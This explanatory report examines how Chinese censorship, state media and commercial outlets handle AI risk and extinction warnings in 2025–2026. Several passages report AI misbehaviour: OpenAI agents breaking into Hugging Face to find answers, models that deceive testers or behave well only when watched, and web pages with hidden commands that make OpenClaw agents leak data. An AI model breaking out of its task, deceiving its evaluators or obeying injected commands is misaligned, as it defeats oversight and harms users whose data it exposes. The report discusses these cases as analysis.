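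Many directives restrict coverage without banning it. According to *瘟疫下中共宣传指令的时间线*, a timeline of propaganda directives, an order on 2 January 2020 required media covering the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan to rely on official information and avoid speculation. Another order that day, on the US-China trade deal, barred outlets from organising their own coverage, sending unapproved push alerts or reposting unfavourable foreign reports. It also barred social platforms from creating or promoting a topic about the deal.

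A similar order on AI would be hard to notice, because Chinese readers could still find official warnings about loss of control. The order would keep foreign scientists' warnings from trending, and a search for deleted articles alone would not reveal that.

Articles from state-owned outlets can be censored too. In February 2017 two directives targeted articles from The Paper, and an order published that April required "all websites" to find and delete an article quoting a Chinese tax official's criticism of American tax reform, as China Digital Times recorded. The official had accused the United States of risking a tax war, which wasn't a dissident view, but the timing was presumably awkward.

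Leaks have two weaknesses as evidence. First, they have become less common. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* counted 341 leaked directives in 2013 and 2014, then a sharp decline by 2017. Freedom House found the decline worrying because the authorities' ambitions were growing at the same time. Second, leaked directives can be inexact. China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, February 6, 2020* warns that officials sometimes give orders orally, that some orders apply only to one region or industry, and that the date may be when the order leaked. If a directive on human extinction from AI did appear, its importance would depend greatly on whether it came from Beijing or a single provincial office.

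### What has happened to different AI subjects

The table sorts AI subjects by what is known to have happened to comment about them. Those with the clearest evidence of suppression are near the top.

| Subject | What happened | When | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Law professor Lao Dongyan lost her posts and her Weibo account | August 2024 | Strong, but the dispute was over internet IDs |
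| Censorship by Chinese chatbots | Posts about DeepSeek's self-censorship disappeared | January 2025 | Good, though the reason for each deletion is unknown |
| Access to foreign AI tools | Articles calling for it disappeared | By June 2026 | Fair; a secondary account without titles or dates |
| China as an "AI island" | Articles raising the question disappeared | By June 2026 | Fair, for the same reason |
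| AI lowering the quality of creative work | Articles warning of it disappeared | By June 2026 | Fair, for the same reason |
| Job losses | People discussed a court ruling widely; Liu's post stayed up | 2026 | Good evidence of tolerance, within limits |
| Scams | Users complain about fraud online | By June 2026 | A general statement, with no particular case |
| Dependence on chatbots | The state itself restricts such products | By June 2026 | Indirect |
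| Extinction or AI takeover | An article on AI taking over the world ran on several sites | April 2025 | Good evidence that one such article could appear |

Lao's case is the best documented, though it is only partly about AI. She criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019, and later warned that big-data surveillance and a national internet ID would greatly expand state control. According to Wang, the authorities then quickly deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. China Media Project says she lost the account on 7 August because she had defended her criticisms of the internet ID.

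She was posting on Weibo again by August 2025, when one of her short essays disappeared. It was about a force "dragging nearly everyone down", and the part that China Digital Times translated doesn't mention AI. By then the censors may have been watching her as closely as her subject matter. A less famous professor might get away with the same criticism of facial recognition, or might get into trouble without anyone abroad hearing of it.

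Wang also reports the deletion of articles on foreign tools, creative work and the "AI island", the complaint that China is cutting itself off from the rest of the world's AI. Censors would have reason to dislike that complaint, and calls to let in foreign tools, because both criticise the information controls that censors are there to protect. A foreign chatbot that answered freely about Tiananmen would let people get round those controls.

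The creative-work case is harder to explain, because saying that AI makes bad films doesn't obviously threaten anyone in power. The articles may also have criticised official policy, spread too quickly or triggered an automated filter. Wang doesn't give their authors, dates or platforms, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The case is a reason not to assume that censors ignore all non-political complaints about AI.

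Job losses are a safer subject. A Chinese court ruled that a company couldn't legally fire an employee because AI had taken his job, and Wang notes that people widely discussed the case as a balance between innovation and workers' rights. The court had in effect given them permission to talk about it. But censors still limit discussion of layoffs. In December 2025 they removed material about generous payoffs from Canon and other foreign employers, which some people called "malicious compensation" because the payoffs made Chinese companies look bad, according to *CDT's "404 Deleted Content Archive" Summary for December 2025, Part One* (China Digital Times, 2026).

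A CAC campaign against "malicious negativity" in September 2025 put further pressure on pessimistic commentary. Hu Chenfeng, an influencer who talked about the cost of living and poor pensioners, lost his accounts on several platforms. Zhang Xuefeng, who advised students on exams and careers, lost his temporarily. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) links the campaign to China's slowing growth. The "doom" is economic, and neither man seems to have lost his accounts over AI. But a popular careers adviser who told millions of students that AI would make their degrees worthless would be in much the same position as Zhang.

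There is less evidence that the state tolerates public discussion of scams and chatbot dependence. Wang says that concerns about AI, such as scams, can appear when people frame them as responsible governance. On chatbots, she says only that Beijing can quickly restrict products that create emotional dependency. Parents can probably complain about companion chatbots, since it would be strange for the government to forbid discussion of a danger it is regulating. Organising a campaign would be harder because, as Wang explains, the state has dismantled the independent groups that could run one.

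The authorities appear to tolerate discussion of AI causing human extinction. In April 2025 the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) published an article with a headline about superintelligence taking over the world in 2027 and turning humans into "NPCs" (background characters in a video game). The article summarised an American scenario but left out the parts about China. It ran on WeChat, Sina Finance and then The Paper. Zhou Hui's essay calling for an AI law also raised the threat to human survival. Neither text called for stopping the national AI programme, so they don't show how the authorities would treat one that did.

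"Reckless" is therefore probably the riskiest word for the engineer to use. Few reviewers would object if she described at length, as TC260 does, how a model deceives its testers. A claim that the government is ignoring the problem would be harder to publish, even if it were accurate.

### Telling censorship from lack of interest

When a search returns no posts, censors may have removed them, writers may have held back, or nobody may have cared. A deleted post is better evidence, because at least one person cared enough to write it, but it doesn't show who removed it or why. China Digital Times includes posts that their authors took down, voluntarily or under pressure. A post may also be removed for reasons unrelated to its subject. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) looked closely at 150 censored WeChat posts and found political commentary, but also rumours, tabloid gossip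 and falsehoods, a number of them fairly harmless. A deleted article claiming that AI will kill everyone by March might have been removed as a rumour.

The lists of deleted posts are also a poor measure of how often censors act against AI commentary. China Digital Times added 425 items in the year to 10 December 2025, a tiny fraction of all deleted posts. Its editors watch accounts that censors often target, and say their archive may not be representative of the wider internet. Those accounts probably belong to lawyers, journalists and social critics more often than to machine-learning engineers. The summary for the first part of December 2025 does not list AI among the month's main topics, but censors could have removed a dozen essays on AI safety without the editors noticing.

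Posts that stay up are also useful evidence, because they show what a platform tolerated from a particular author at a particular time. A platform may leave up a warning from a DeepSeek employee who attacks Anthropic but remove the same warning from a human rights lawyer. Private conversations help as well, though the anonymous ones with staff at Chinese AI companies reveal little about the general public.

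An experiment would separate these explanations better than any archive. The randomised study avoided the well-known limits of passive observation, on which earlier research had relied, by submitting posts to Chinese sites and recording which ones got through. Researchers could do the same with matched essays about AI: one on extinction, one on extinction that blames government policy, one asking readers to sign a petition, and one on a dull software update. If the first extinction essay got through as often as the one on the software update, censors would be a poor explanation for how little extinction is discussed. Self-censorship would still be possible, since the test can't count essays that people decide not to write. Real-name registration also makes such an experiment riskier, because whoever lends an account would have to answer for the posts.

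## What state media say about AI risk

State-owned outlets in China publish warnings that people could lose control of AI, and in 2026 some raised the possibility of human extinction. The tone varies with the speaker, the outlet's readers and, above all, whether the warning comes with a proposal that would hold China back.

### The American warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Global Times summarised the report for Chinese readers under a headline about a "doomsday warning", and on 10 September the website of Guangming Daily, another central newspaper, carried the story. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, a straight news summary without ridicule or speculation about what Anthropic had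 to gain. It includes the researchers' view that AI was advancing far faster than expected and their qualification that the worst danger wasn't imminent.

State media's tone changed within days. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI's abilities were outpacing the safeguards. He proposed that companies, the United States and other democracies coordinate to slow AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI made similar calls. Global Times attacked the idea on Sunday, and China Daily and the Foreign Ministry followed on Monday. CNA quoted all three responses. The phrase "hidden agenda" comes from Newsweek's account of the Global Times editorial, as relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti.

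| Who | On American motives | On the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times, 13 September | A "Cold War playbook" with a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI | Excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control" |
| China Daily, 14 September | A "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance | A safety framework without China is "not quite global" |
| Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry, 14 September | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" disrupt global governance | AI affects the well-being of all humanity |

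None of these statements denies that AI could get out of control. Global Times even assumed the danger was real when it argued that leaving China out would increase it. According to Newsweek, Global Times also conceded that Amodei's statement looked reasonable at first glance.

Foreign reports sometimes blurred this distinction. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, began its story by saying that China had dismissed American warnings about AI's dangers as "fearmongering". Further down, it reported that Guo had been asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States.

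The accusation about motives has some basis. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's advice to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". But this motive was not "hidden", because he published it. He argued that a bigger lead would give democracies breathing room to slow down. Someone who sincerely feared both runaway AI and the Chinese Communist Party could give the same advice for that reason.

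Qian's own reporting shows why even a sincere American promise to slow down might not reassure Beijing. Several people in Washington told her that tighter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. A promise to slow down once America is far enough ahead could look to Beijing much like a plan to stay ahead indefinitely.

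But AI's abilities may be outpacing the safeguards, as Amodei argues, even if his motive is to protect Anthropic's sales or American power. The passages that CNA quoted from the two editorials don't address that claim or suggest a pace that China would accept.

A year earlier, China Daily had published a more careful article on the same problem by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI had a lot to gain by talking up his company's technology. He added that leaders in other world-changing sciences don't issue such existential warnings. A reader could distrust Altman after reading the article and still think the warnings deserved attention.

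### Zeng Yi in People's Daily

On 9 January 2026 People's Daily published a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Chinese headline, 为何全球关注超级人工智能, is neutral and means roughly "Why the world is paying attention to super AI". Five weeks later China Daily published an English version of Zeng's remarks for foreign readers, *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose full headline ends with a call for caution, "Better slow than sorry".

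Zeng treats artificial general intelligence as a tool, but he thinks a superintelligence would be a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness, and that people would struggle to understand or control it. Its abilities would magnify small differences between its goals and human values, which could have catastrophic results.

Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they rate highly. Zeng expects this to fail with superintelligence, and would rather the AI develop empathy, altruism and moral intuition of its own.

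That proposal fits awkwardly with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. A machine that acts on its own moral judgement might refuse an order it considers wrong, and presumably that is the purpose of giving it moral judgement. Zeng still seems to support human control, though. At a forum in Beijing on 4 July, he said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI and that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always existed. Guancha, a commercial news site, used the remark about extinction as the headline of its report on the speech.

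Zeng concluded in the dialogue that it's better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety. Taken alone, this conclusion is close to the position China Daily attacked seven months after it published the dialogue. Zeng also said that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent reckless development.

The two proposals differ in what accompanies the advice. Zeng wanted an international institution, praised two new United Nations bodies on AI and recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative. He didn't name any company that should wait or any Chinese policy that should change. Amodei's version involved a group of countries that didn't include China. An editor could like the first proposal and dislike the second without having changed their mind about superintelligence.

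It is harder to tell how far the dialogue represents the views of People's Daily. A staff commentator took part, which gives it more backing than an outside contribution would have. But the argument is Zeng's, and China Daily added a note that the views weren't necessarily its own. At a minimum, the Party's main newspaper considered superintelligence a suitable subject for its readers and published a scientist's view that it might be uncontrollable.

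### The "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi

Qiushi published a stronger warning in its 22nd issue of 2026, on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that don't match human expectations, and might even pose major risks to human survival.

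In English, an intelligence explosion usually means runaway recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers understand the phrase in Qiushi more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". That could mean little more than rapid progress. The Qiushi article doesn't define the term, but an earlier passage supports the stronger reading by describing advanced agents as showing signs of continuous self-evolution, with limits that are hard to predict with traditional assessments.

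Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet as authoritative as Qiushi, jacquesthibs reports. The outlet matters at least as much as the language. A framework from the cybersecurity committee TC260 had already mentioned sudden leaps in intelligence and risks to human survival, but few Party officials outside the field are likely to read it, while many more read Qiushi.

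The warning is a small part of a long article and follows passages on deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities, and autonomous weapons. The author names no model, so readers can't tell whether the "signs" came from OpenAI's agents, Moonshot's Kimi K3 or both.

Most of the rest is about international politics. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, and complains that "certain countries" use export controls and small groups of countries to bypass the United Nations. Qing Yuan presents extinction as another reason why no country can manage alone, and proposes step-by-step cooperation rather than a slowdown.

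It is hard to tell from the byline whose opinion this is. Qiushi often gives its authors' posts, as it did in May with an article on AI and international competition by Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, but it lists no post or institution for Qing Yuan (青原). The name may be a pen name, which Party publications often use for work by their own staff or a writing team. If so, the article could carry more authority than a professor's, because it would come from inside the journal, but less than an official's, because no ministry would have to act on it.

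The article can be read as a sign of policy because the Central Committee owns the journal, it is presented as an explanation of Xi's July speech, and it came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The timing is the weakest of these reasons, because Qiushi comes out twice a month and would have had a mid-November issue anyway.

However, the article's quotations from Xi's speech don't mention an intelligence explosion or a threat to human survival. The author or an editor added those ideas. A new Party line would also normally spread to other papers, but several prominent articles over the next two weeks didn't use the phrase. On 19 November, Guangming Daily briefly mentioned loss of control in an article about helping poorer countries use AI. On 1 December, Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy, mentioned "system loss of control" in a People's Daily article, but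 not extinction.

Earlier in the year, in June, Qiushi's sister journal Red Flag Manuscript had published a quite different view. Yang Jianlei wrote that AI was not a mysterious "digital life" and that panic about machines replacing humans came from not understanding the technology. He thought such misunderstandings could lead to strategic misjudgements if they were not corrected. He may have meant replacing humans in jobs, but his insistence that AI is a production tool without consciousness is hard to reconcile with Zeng's account of a life-like entity.

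In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On the 24th, Qiushi's website published Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"). The article explained the incident to non-specialists by comparing the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. It also retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that covers the planet in paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal, and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control.

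Zhong Yan also quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. But the article sided with those who call loss of control a "real" risk. The blame in its title was aimed at Europe, for regulating too strictly, and at America, for paying too little attention to safety. The article offered the break-in as proof of its criticism of America.

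Qiushi's editors most likely published the November article because they had come to consider extinction a legitimate subject, helped by the July incident and TC260's newer texts. The article changes what Party officials may read and repeat, but it doesn't show that the leadership has decided anything. Much better evidence would be a member of the Politburo Standing Committee using the same words, or a plan that gave a ministry a task and a deadline.

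### The OpenClaw warnings

State media spread practical warnings more energetically. In early 2026, many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can use a computer on its owner's behalf. Its mascot is a lobster, so Chinese users talked about "raising lobsters". Concordia AI tracked the official response.

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | The industry ministry's vulnerability database | It reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions |
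| Mid-March | CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team | It warned of malicious plug-ins, known flaws, misread instructions and web pages with hidden commands that make the agent leak data |
| After CNCERT's warning | People's Daily | It reported the warning, and WeChat users forwarded the report more than 100,000 times |
| A week after CNCERT's warning | The Ministry of State Security | It published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation |
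| After the manual | RedNote, a social platform | "Safe lobster farming manual" passed 1 million views |
| Later | CNCERT and TC260 | CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers; TC260 drafted a guide covering everything from installation to removal |

The two figures are for different warnings on different platforms, so they can't be added together or treated as one audience. Forwarding takes more effort than viewing, so the smaller number is arguably more impressive. Neither figure shows whether anyone changed a setting or removed the program. The joke in the manual's title probably helped too, since even people who have never used an agent might share a secret police ministry's advice on lobsters.

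Still, the notices had advantages that an article on superintelligence lacks. They named a product people were using that week, described harm that could happen to the reader, and did not require anyone to question national policy. Liu Liehong, who runs the National Data Administration, could use OpenClaw to argue that a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator", criticizing a product without criticizing the drive to put agents everywhere.

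CNCERT's list includes agents that misread their owners' intentions and act on the mistake, which is a small and usually reversible case of AI doing what nobody wanted. Officials could have used the episode to explain the larger fear, loss of control, to the public, but the warnings that Concordia describes treated the episode mainly as a computer security problem.

### Opportunity, manageable risk, foreign threat and Chinese responsibility

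Four ways of presenting AI recur in these articles. The articles illustrate how each one works and where a warning about loss of control fits into it, but they are too few to establish how common each one is. That would take a content analysis that coded every article on AI in several newspapers over a fixed period and treated Chinese and English editions separately.

The first frame presents AI as an opportunity. During the annual session of parliament in March 2026, the Chinese-language Global Times gave an opinion page to AI as a source of economic growth. Zhou Yunjie, the chairman of the appliance maker Haier, looked forward to products that could think, learn and evolve. Eight months later, Qiushi listed self-evolving agents among the challenges of global governance. Home appliances are unlikely to escape human control, but state media presented the ability to evolve as a selling point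 on a business page and as a danger in an article on governance.

The second frame is that AI is risky but the risks are manageable. Two days after Xi's July speech, a Qiushi Online commentator used his comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The commentator wrote that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. The dangers mentioned in the article were biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data, all of which regulators already deal with.

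The overseas edition of People's Daily discussed an even more everyday risk in a series on the questions Xi had raised in Shanghai. Wang Meihua took the question "When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?" and wrote about students who let AI do their homework. She argued that thinking is like a muscle and weakens if people stop using it. This is a reasonable worry, but it is very different from the danger posed by agents like those that had broken into Hugging Face that month.

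Zhang's December article lists loss of control in the same sentence as hallucinations, deepfakes and misuse of data. It recommends much the same measures for all of them: monitoring, audit trails, emergency drills and a human who can step in when a high-risk system fails. These measures are sensible for an agent that makes mistakes, but they rely on monitoring to reveal the danger. They may not work on a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, a behaviour TC260 had described in September.

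The third frame presents foreigners as the threat. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has used it most consistently. In a Qiushi article of 15 April 2026, he listed foreign-backed subversion and great-power competition over technology among six threats to China. He also wrote of AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilisation, citing its use in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, according to Trivium China (2026). Chen was writing about military uses of AI, although "human civilisation" sounds like the language of extinction.

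The Chinese spy chief's September essay warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a pretext for technology controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems. The Global Times made a similar complaint the same day. But *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, and the essay didn't mention the American calls to slow down.

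Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a think tank with links to the intelligence services, made a similar case in late November. His article appeared on the front page of Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains officials. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he wrote that institutions were lagging behind technology, and that deepfakes and cognitive manipulation could interfere with the state's decisions. He also accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals.

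Fu wanted leaders to prepare for the worst, and he proposed a national AI network that would combine data from many state bodies and monitor threats in real time. His main concern was hostile people using AI rather than AI acting for itself. That is probably why, in Hoje Macau's account, he doesn't raise the possibility of losing control of an AI system with that much reach.

The fourth frame presents China as the responsible power. The Qiushi Online commentator promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system in 30 of them. The Guangming Daily article proposed preventing loss of control through education, better infrastructure and jointly negotiated rules. Shared rules could help prevent loss of control, but it's less clear how more mobile phone masts in poorer countries would. The authors seem to have linked a currently popular concern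 to an aid programme they already supported.

Articles often combine these frames. Zhong Yan's July article used three of them. It accepted the danger, blamed American regulation and praised Xi's proposals. This combination probably explains why a Party website could publish such a frank account of AI escaping its testers.

How state media discuss AI risk also depends on the audience. After the New York Times predicted that China would soon have its own "freak-out" over AI and rein in its companies, the English-language Global Times replied in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*. It called the prediction fiction and described public discussion in China as "notably more clear-eyed". The reply mentioned risk awareness and the need to keep AI controllable, but it gave foreign readers little indication that Qiushi had warned Party officials about risks to human survival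 that same month.

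## What commercial media and social platforms carry

Chinese technology sites and WeChat accounts report Western warnings about superintelligence quickly, at length and mostly without mockery. They report the same authors' passages about China more selectively.

This interest predates ChatGPT. In April 2017 Stephen Hawking opened a large internet conference in Beijing by video, saying that powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" (South China Morning Post, 2017). State media reported the warning to foreign readers without playing it down. CGTN (2017), the state broadcaster's international arm, ran the headline *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* Ma's (2017) China Daily article, *Hawking highlights huge risks from AI*, began with Hal, the fictional spaceship computer that clashes with its crew.

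The portal China.com published the full text of Stephen Hawking's speech at GMIC Beijing 2017 on its gaming pages, as *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017). The science outlet 知识分子 (The Intellectual) also published the full speech, along with Hawking's answers to eight questions from Chinese scientists, investors, technology figures and internet users.

By then Chinese publishers had also translated Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (2021) found that writers on WeChat often cited both books when discussing AI ethics.

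### How critical the early discussion was

The early academic studies seem to contradict each other. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020) studied 140,000 articles about AI published on WeChat and People's Daily Online between 2015 and 2018. They found the two surprisingly similar, though they had expected WeChat to challenge the official view. Companies and government bodies dominated both, and most articles praised AI's economic potential, with little critical debate.

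Mao and Shi-Kupfer found much more worry in 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts from 2014 to the end of 2020. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students.

| View of AI | WeChat articles | Zhihu posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly risky | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Mainly beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Both, or neutral | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |

On each platform, about one in ten concerns was for humanity as a whole. Some writers feared that machines would surpass and threaten people, and often illustrated this fear with American science fiction. Others worried that AI would leave people isolated or less human.

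Most of the contradiction probably comes from how the researchers searched. Mao and Shi-Kupfer looked for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", terms that people with doubts about AI are more likely to use, and excluded purely factual news. Zeng and colleagues counted all kinds of articles about AI. A small amount of worried discussion could easily have existed within much larger promotional coverage.

WeChat writers also tended to look abroad for examples of AI's harms, years before Chinese newspapers blamed the United States for rogue AI. When these writers discussed biased algorithms, most of their examples were foreign, such as Amazon's recruiting software, which favoured men. The only Chinese examples of discrimination were commercial platforms that charged some customers more than others.

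Ordinary users often criticize through jokes. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) compared 20,037 posts by institutions and ordinary users on Weibo, a platform similar to X, from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed emotions, especially through satire.

Some satire about AI mocks its mistakes rather than its dangers, though. A humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers changed one character in the Chinese for "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) to get 人工智障, roughly "artificial stupidity", and listed AI's failures. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* translated the piece. People who mainly know AI for silly mistakes may find it hard to take superintelligence seriously.

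Chinese journalists have also published dozens of investigations into AI's effects on people's lives and work, according to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* *Scrutinizing algorithms* (2024), a study of 23 such investigations, concluded that AI gives reporters some room for critical work even in an authoritarian country.

### Four Western essays

The best evidence on how Chinese media treat warnings about superintelligence is *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026). Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources discussing four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years.

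| Essay | Main idea | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
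| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Of the 61 sources, 85 per cent took no position on the essay's content. Duff describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", but his figure supports "serious" better than "sympathetic", because someone can summarise an argument carefully without believing it.

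Some Chinese commercial media and social media posts are sympathetic to warnings about AI risk. The day after Amodei's essay came out, Xinzhiyuan published an urgent summary and called him "gentle and elegant", even though he is one of the best-known supporters of American controls on chip exports to China and the essay describes the Communist Party as a threat. On Zhihu, one user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car goes over a cliff.

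Xinzhiyuan and another WeChat account, Synced (机器之心), produced some of the best coverage. Each has millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly reprint their work. Large commercial outlets, including Sina Finance and the financial site Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), covered all four essays extensively. The Paper was the only state outlet to cover any of them, and it covered only "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay. The only other official coverage was a state-backed think tank's discussion of "Superintelligence Strategy".

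The readership figures are estimates. Most articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than 100,000. Zhihu threads reached nearly 200,000 views for "AI 2027" and nearly 280,000 for Amodei's essay. WeChat had more than 1.2 billion monthly users in China in 2020, so a million views would represent less than 0.1 per cent of them, even if each view came from a different person.

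Duff thinks the audience matters more than its size suggests, because the people who write for these accounts may influence officials and staff at AI companies. This is plausible, but a collection of articles can't show who read them or whether anyone changed their mind.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an earlier study posted on the forum LessWrong, found a much smaller audience. It examined nine Chinese items from the first days after the scenario's release in April 2025. The only full Chinese translation it found had 105 views, and the post described engagement as low almost everywhere. But it had no view counts for Xinzhiyuan's article on Sina Finance or The Paper, and its search ended after a few days. By then the main Zhihu thread already had 155,480 views.

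They also noticed that several Chinese writers described the 71-page report as having 76 pages, which suggests that the writers copied from one another. If copying was also common among Duff's 61 sources, they represent fewer than 61 independent decisions about what to print.

### Leaving out China

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of Duff's sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60 per cent (about 12 articles) for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent (about 4) for Amodei's essay, with just over 20 articles on each.

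The smallest changes were to wording. Amodei had written about the Chinese government, but the outlet 硅星GenAI wrote in general terms about the "misuse" of AI "for seizing power". A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Xinzhiyuan's "NPCs" article on "AI 2027" went further and left China out.

Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Chinese readers could learn from the translation that Amodei fears what authoritarian governments might do with AI, but not that he fears China's government in particular.

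Some cuts also removed discussion of AI's dangers. An account on the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two "AI 2027" co-authors, with Chinese subtitles. The excerpt ended before the parts on the race with China and on misalignment. According to the LessWrong post, a check of the account didn't find the rest.

A few people found ways to include the sensitive parts. One blogger called China "East Big" (东大), though the LessWrong post questions whether he lived in China. Another, in a post that had 24 views, described the scenario as "a science fiction article" and retold it fairly fully, including the theft of an American model and the parts about Taiwan.

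The Zhihu thread was more open. Users discussed American chip controls and competition with China, and many complained that the report was biased against China. Some dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" meant to influence American policy. So users could discuss competition with the United States, but repeating a foreigner's description of the Party as dangerous was probably much riskier than complaining that foreigners were unfair to China.

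### Self-censorship, reader interest or orders

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of the cuts without instructions from the state. The original essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, even though "AI 2027" includes scenarios of a coup against the Party and of Chinese AI systems betraying it. Some Chinese articles also discussed China openly. If the state had issued a general order to remove such discussion, the cuts should have been more uniform, and the authorities would have had good reason to block the originals too.

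That doesn't rule out a more limited directive to a few large outlets, which would be hard to detect from their articles.

Reader interest explains some of the omissions. People who follow a technology account probably care more about what the next model can do than about deterrence between states, which could be why "Superintelligence Strategy", the essay most concerned with deterrence, attracted only six articles. Investors seem to have their own interests. "Situational Awareness" received a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well.

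Self-censorship explains the missing paragraph in the Wall Street News translation better than a lack of interest does. An editor who expected people to read almost all of a long essay had little reason to think this one paragraph would bore them. Self-censorship also explains the headhunting firm's phrase "large state entities", since a recruiter has nothing to gain from publishing an attack on the Party and could lose its account.

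Self-censorship and the wish for more readers could together produce the pattern Duff found, even if no one in the Propaganda Department had read the essays. A headline about the end of humanity attracts readers and has rarely caused trouble as long as the article doesn't blame the Chinese government, so a sensible editor would keep the warnings of doom and remove references to the Party.

The 43 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested doing the same analysis of Western coverage. If most American technology sites also left China out of their summaries of Amodei's essay, the Chinese figure of 18 per cent would look fairly ordinary. Some of the gap between the two essays may also come from their content, since "AI 2027" is about a race between two countries and is difficult to retell with only one of them.

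Duff's sample has other limits. It covers four prominent essays, so it offers little evidence of how editors treat a less famous warning or one by a Chinese author. He could collect only pages that were still online. If censors had deleted the boldest articles, the sample would understate both the censorship and how bold Chinese media were. His sources also served mostly readers who already followed technology or finance, so people who get their news from short videos may never have seen any of them.

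Duff concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent, state-led account of transformative AI, which left room for Western ideas. The LessWrong post had suggested how to tell if that changed. It predicted that if Beijing came to see advanced AI as a critical security matter, it would block more foreign forecasts, allow less variety in domestic discussion and promote its own messages. State media did become more active in the second half of 2026, but commercial sites kept publishing frightening foreign stories.

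### Rogue agents and a resignation in 2026

Chinese readers could follow the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in detail. OpenAI and two outside groups published their reports on 26 August, and by the next day Xinzhiyuan had compared them in a long article, *OpenAI首次公开入侵Hugging Face完整报告* (2026). Wall Street News and Sina both carried it.

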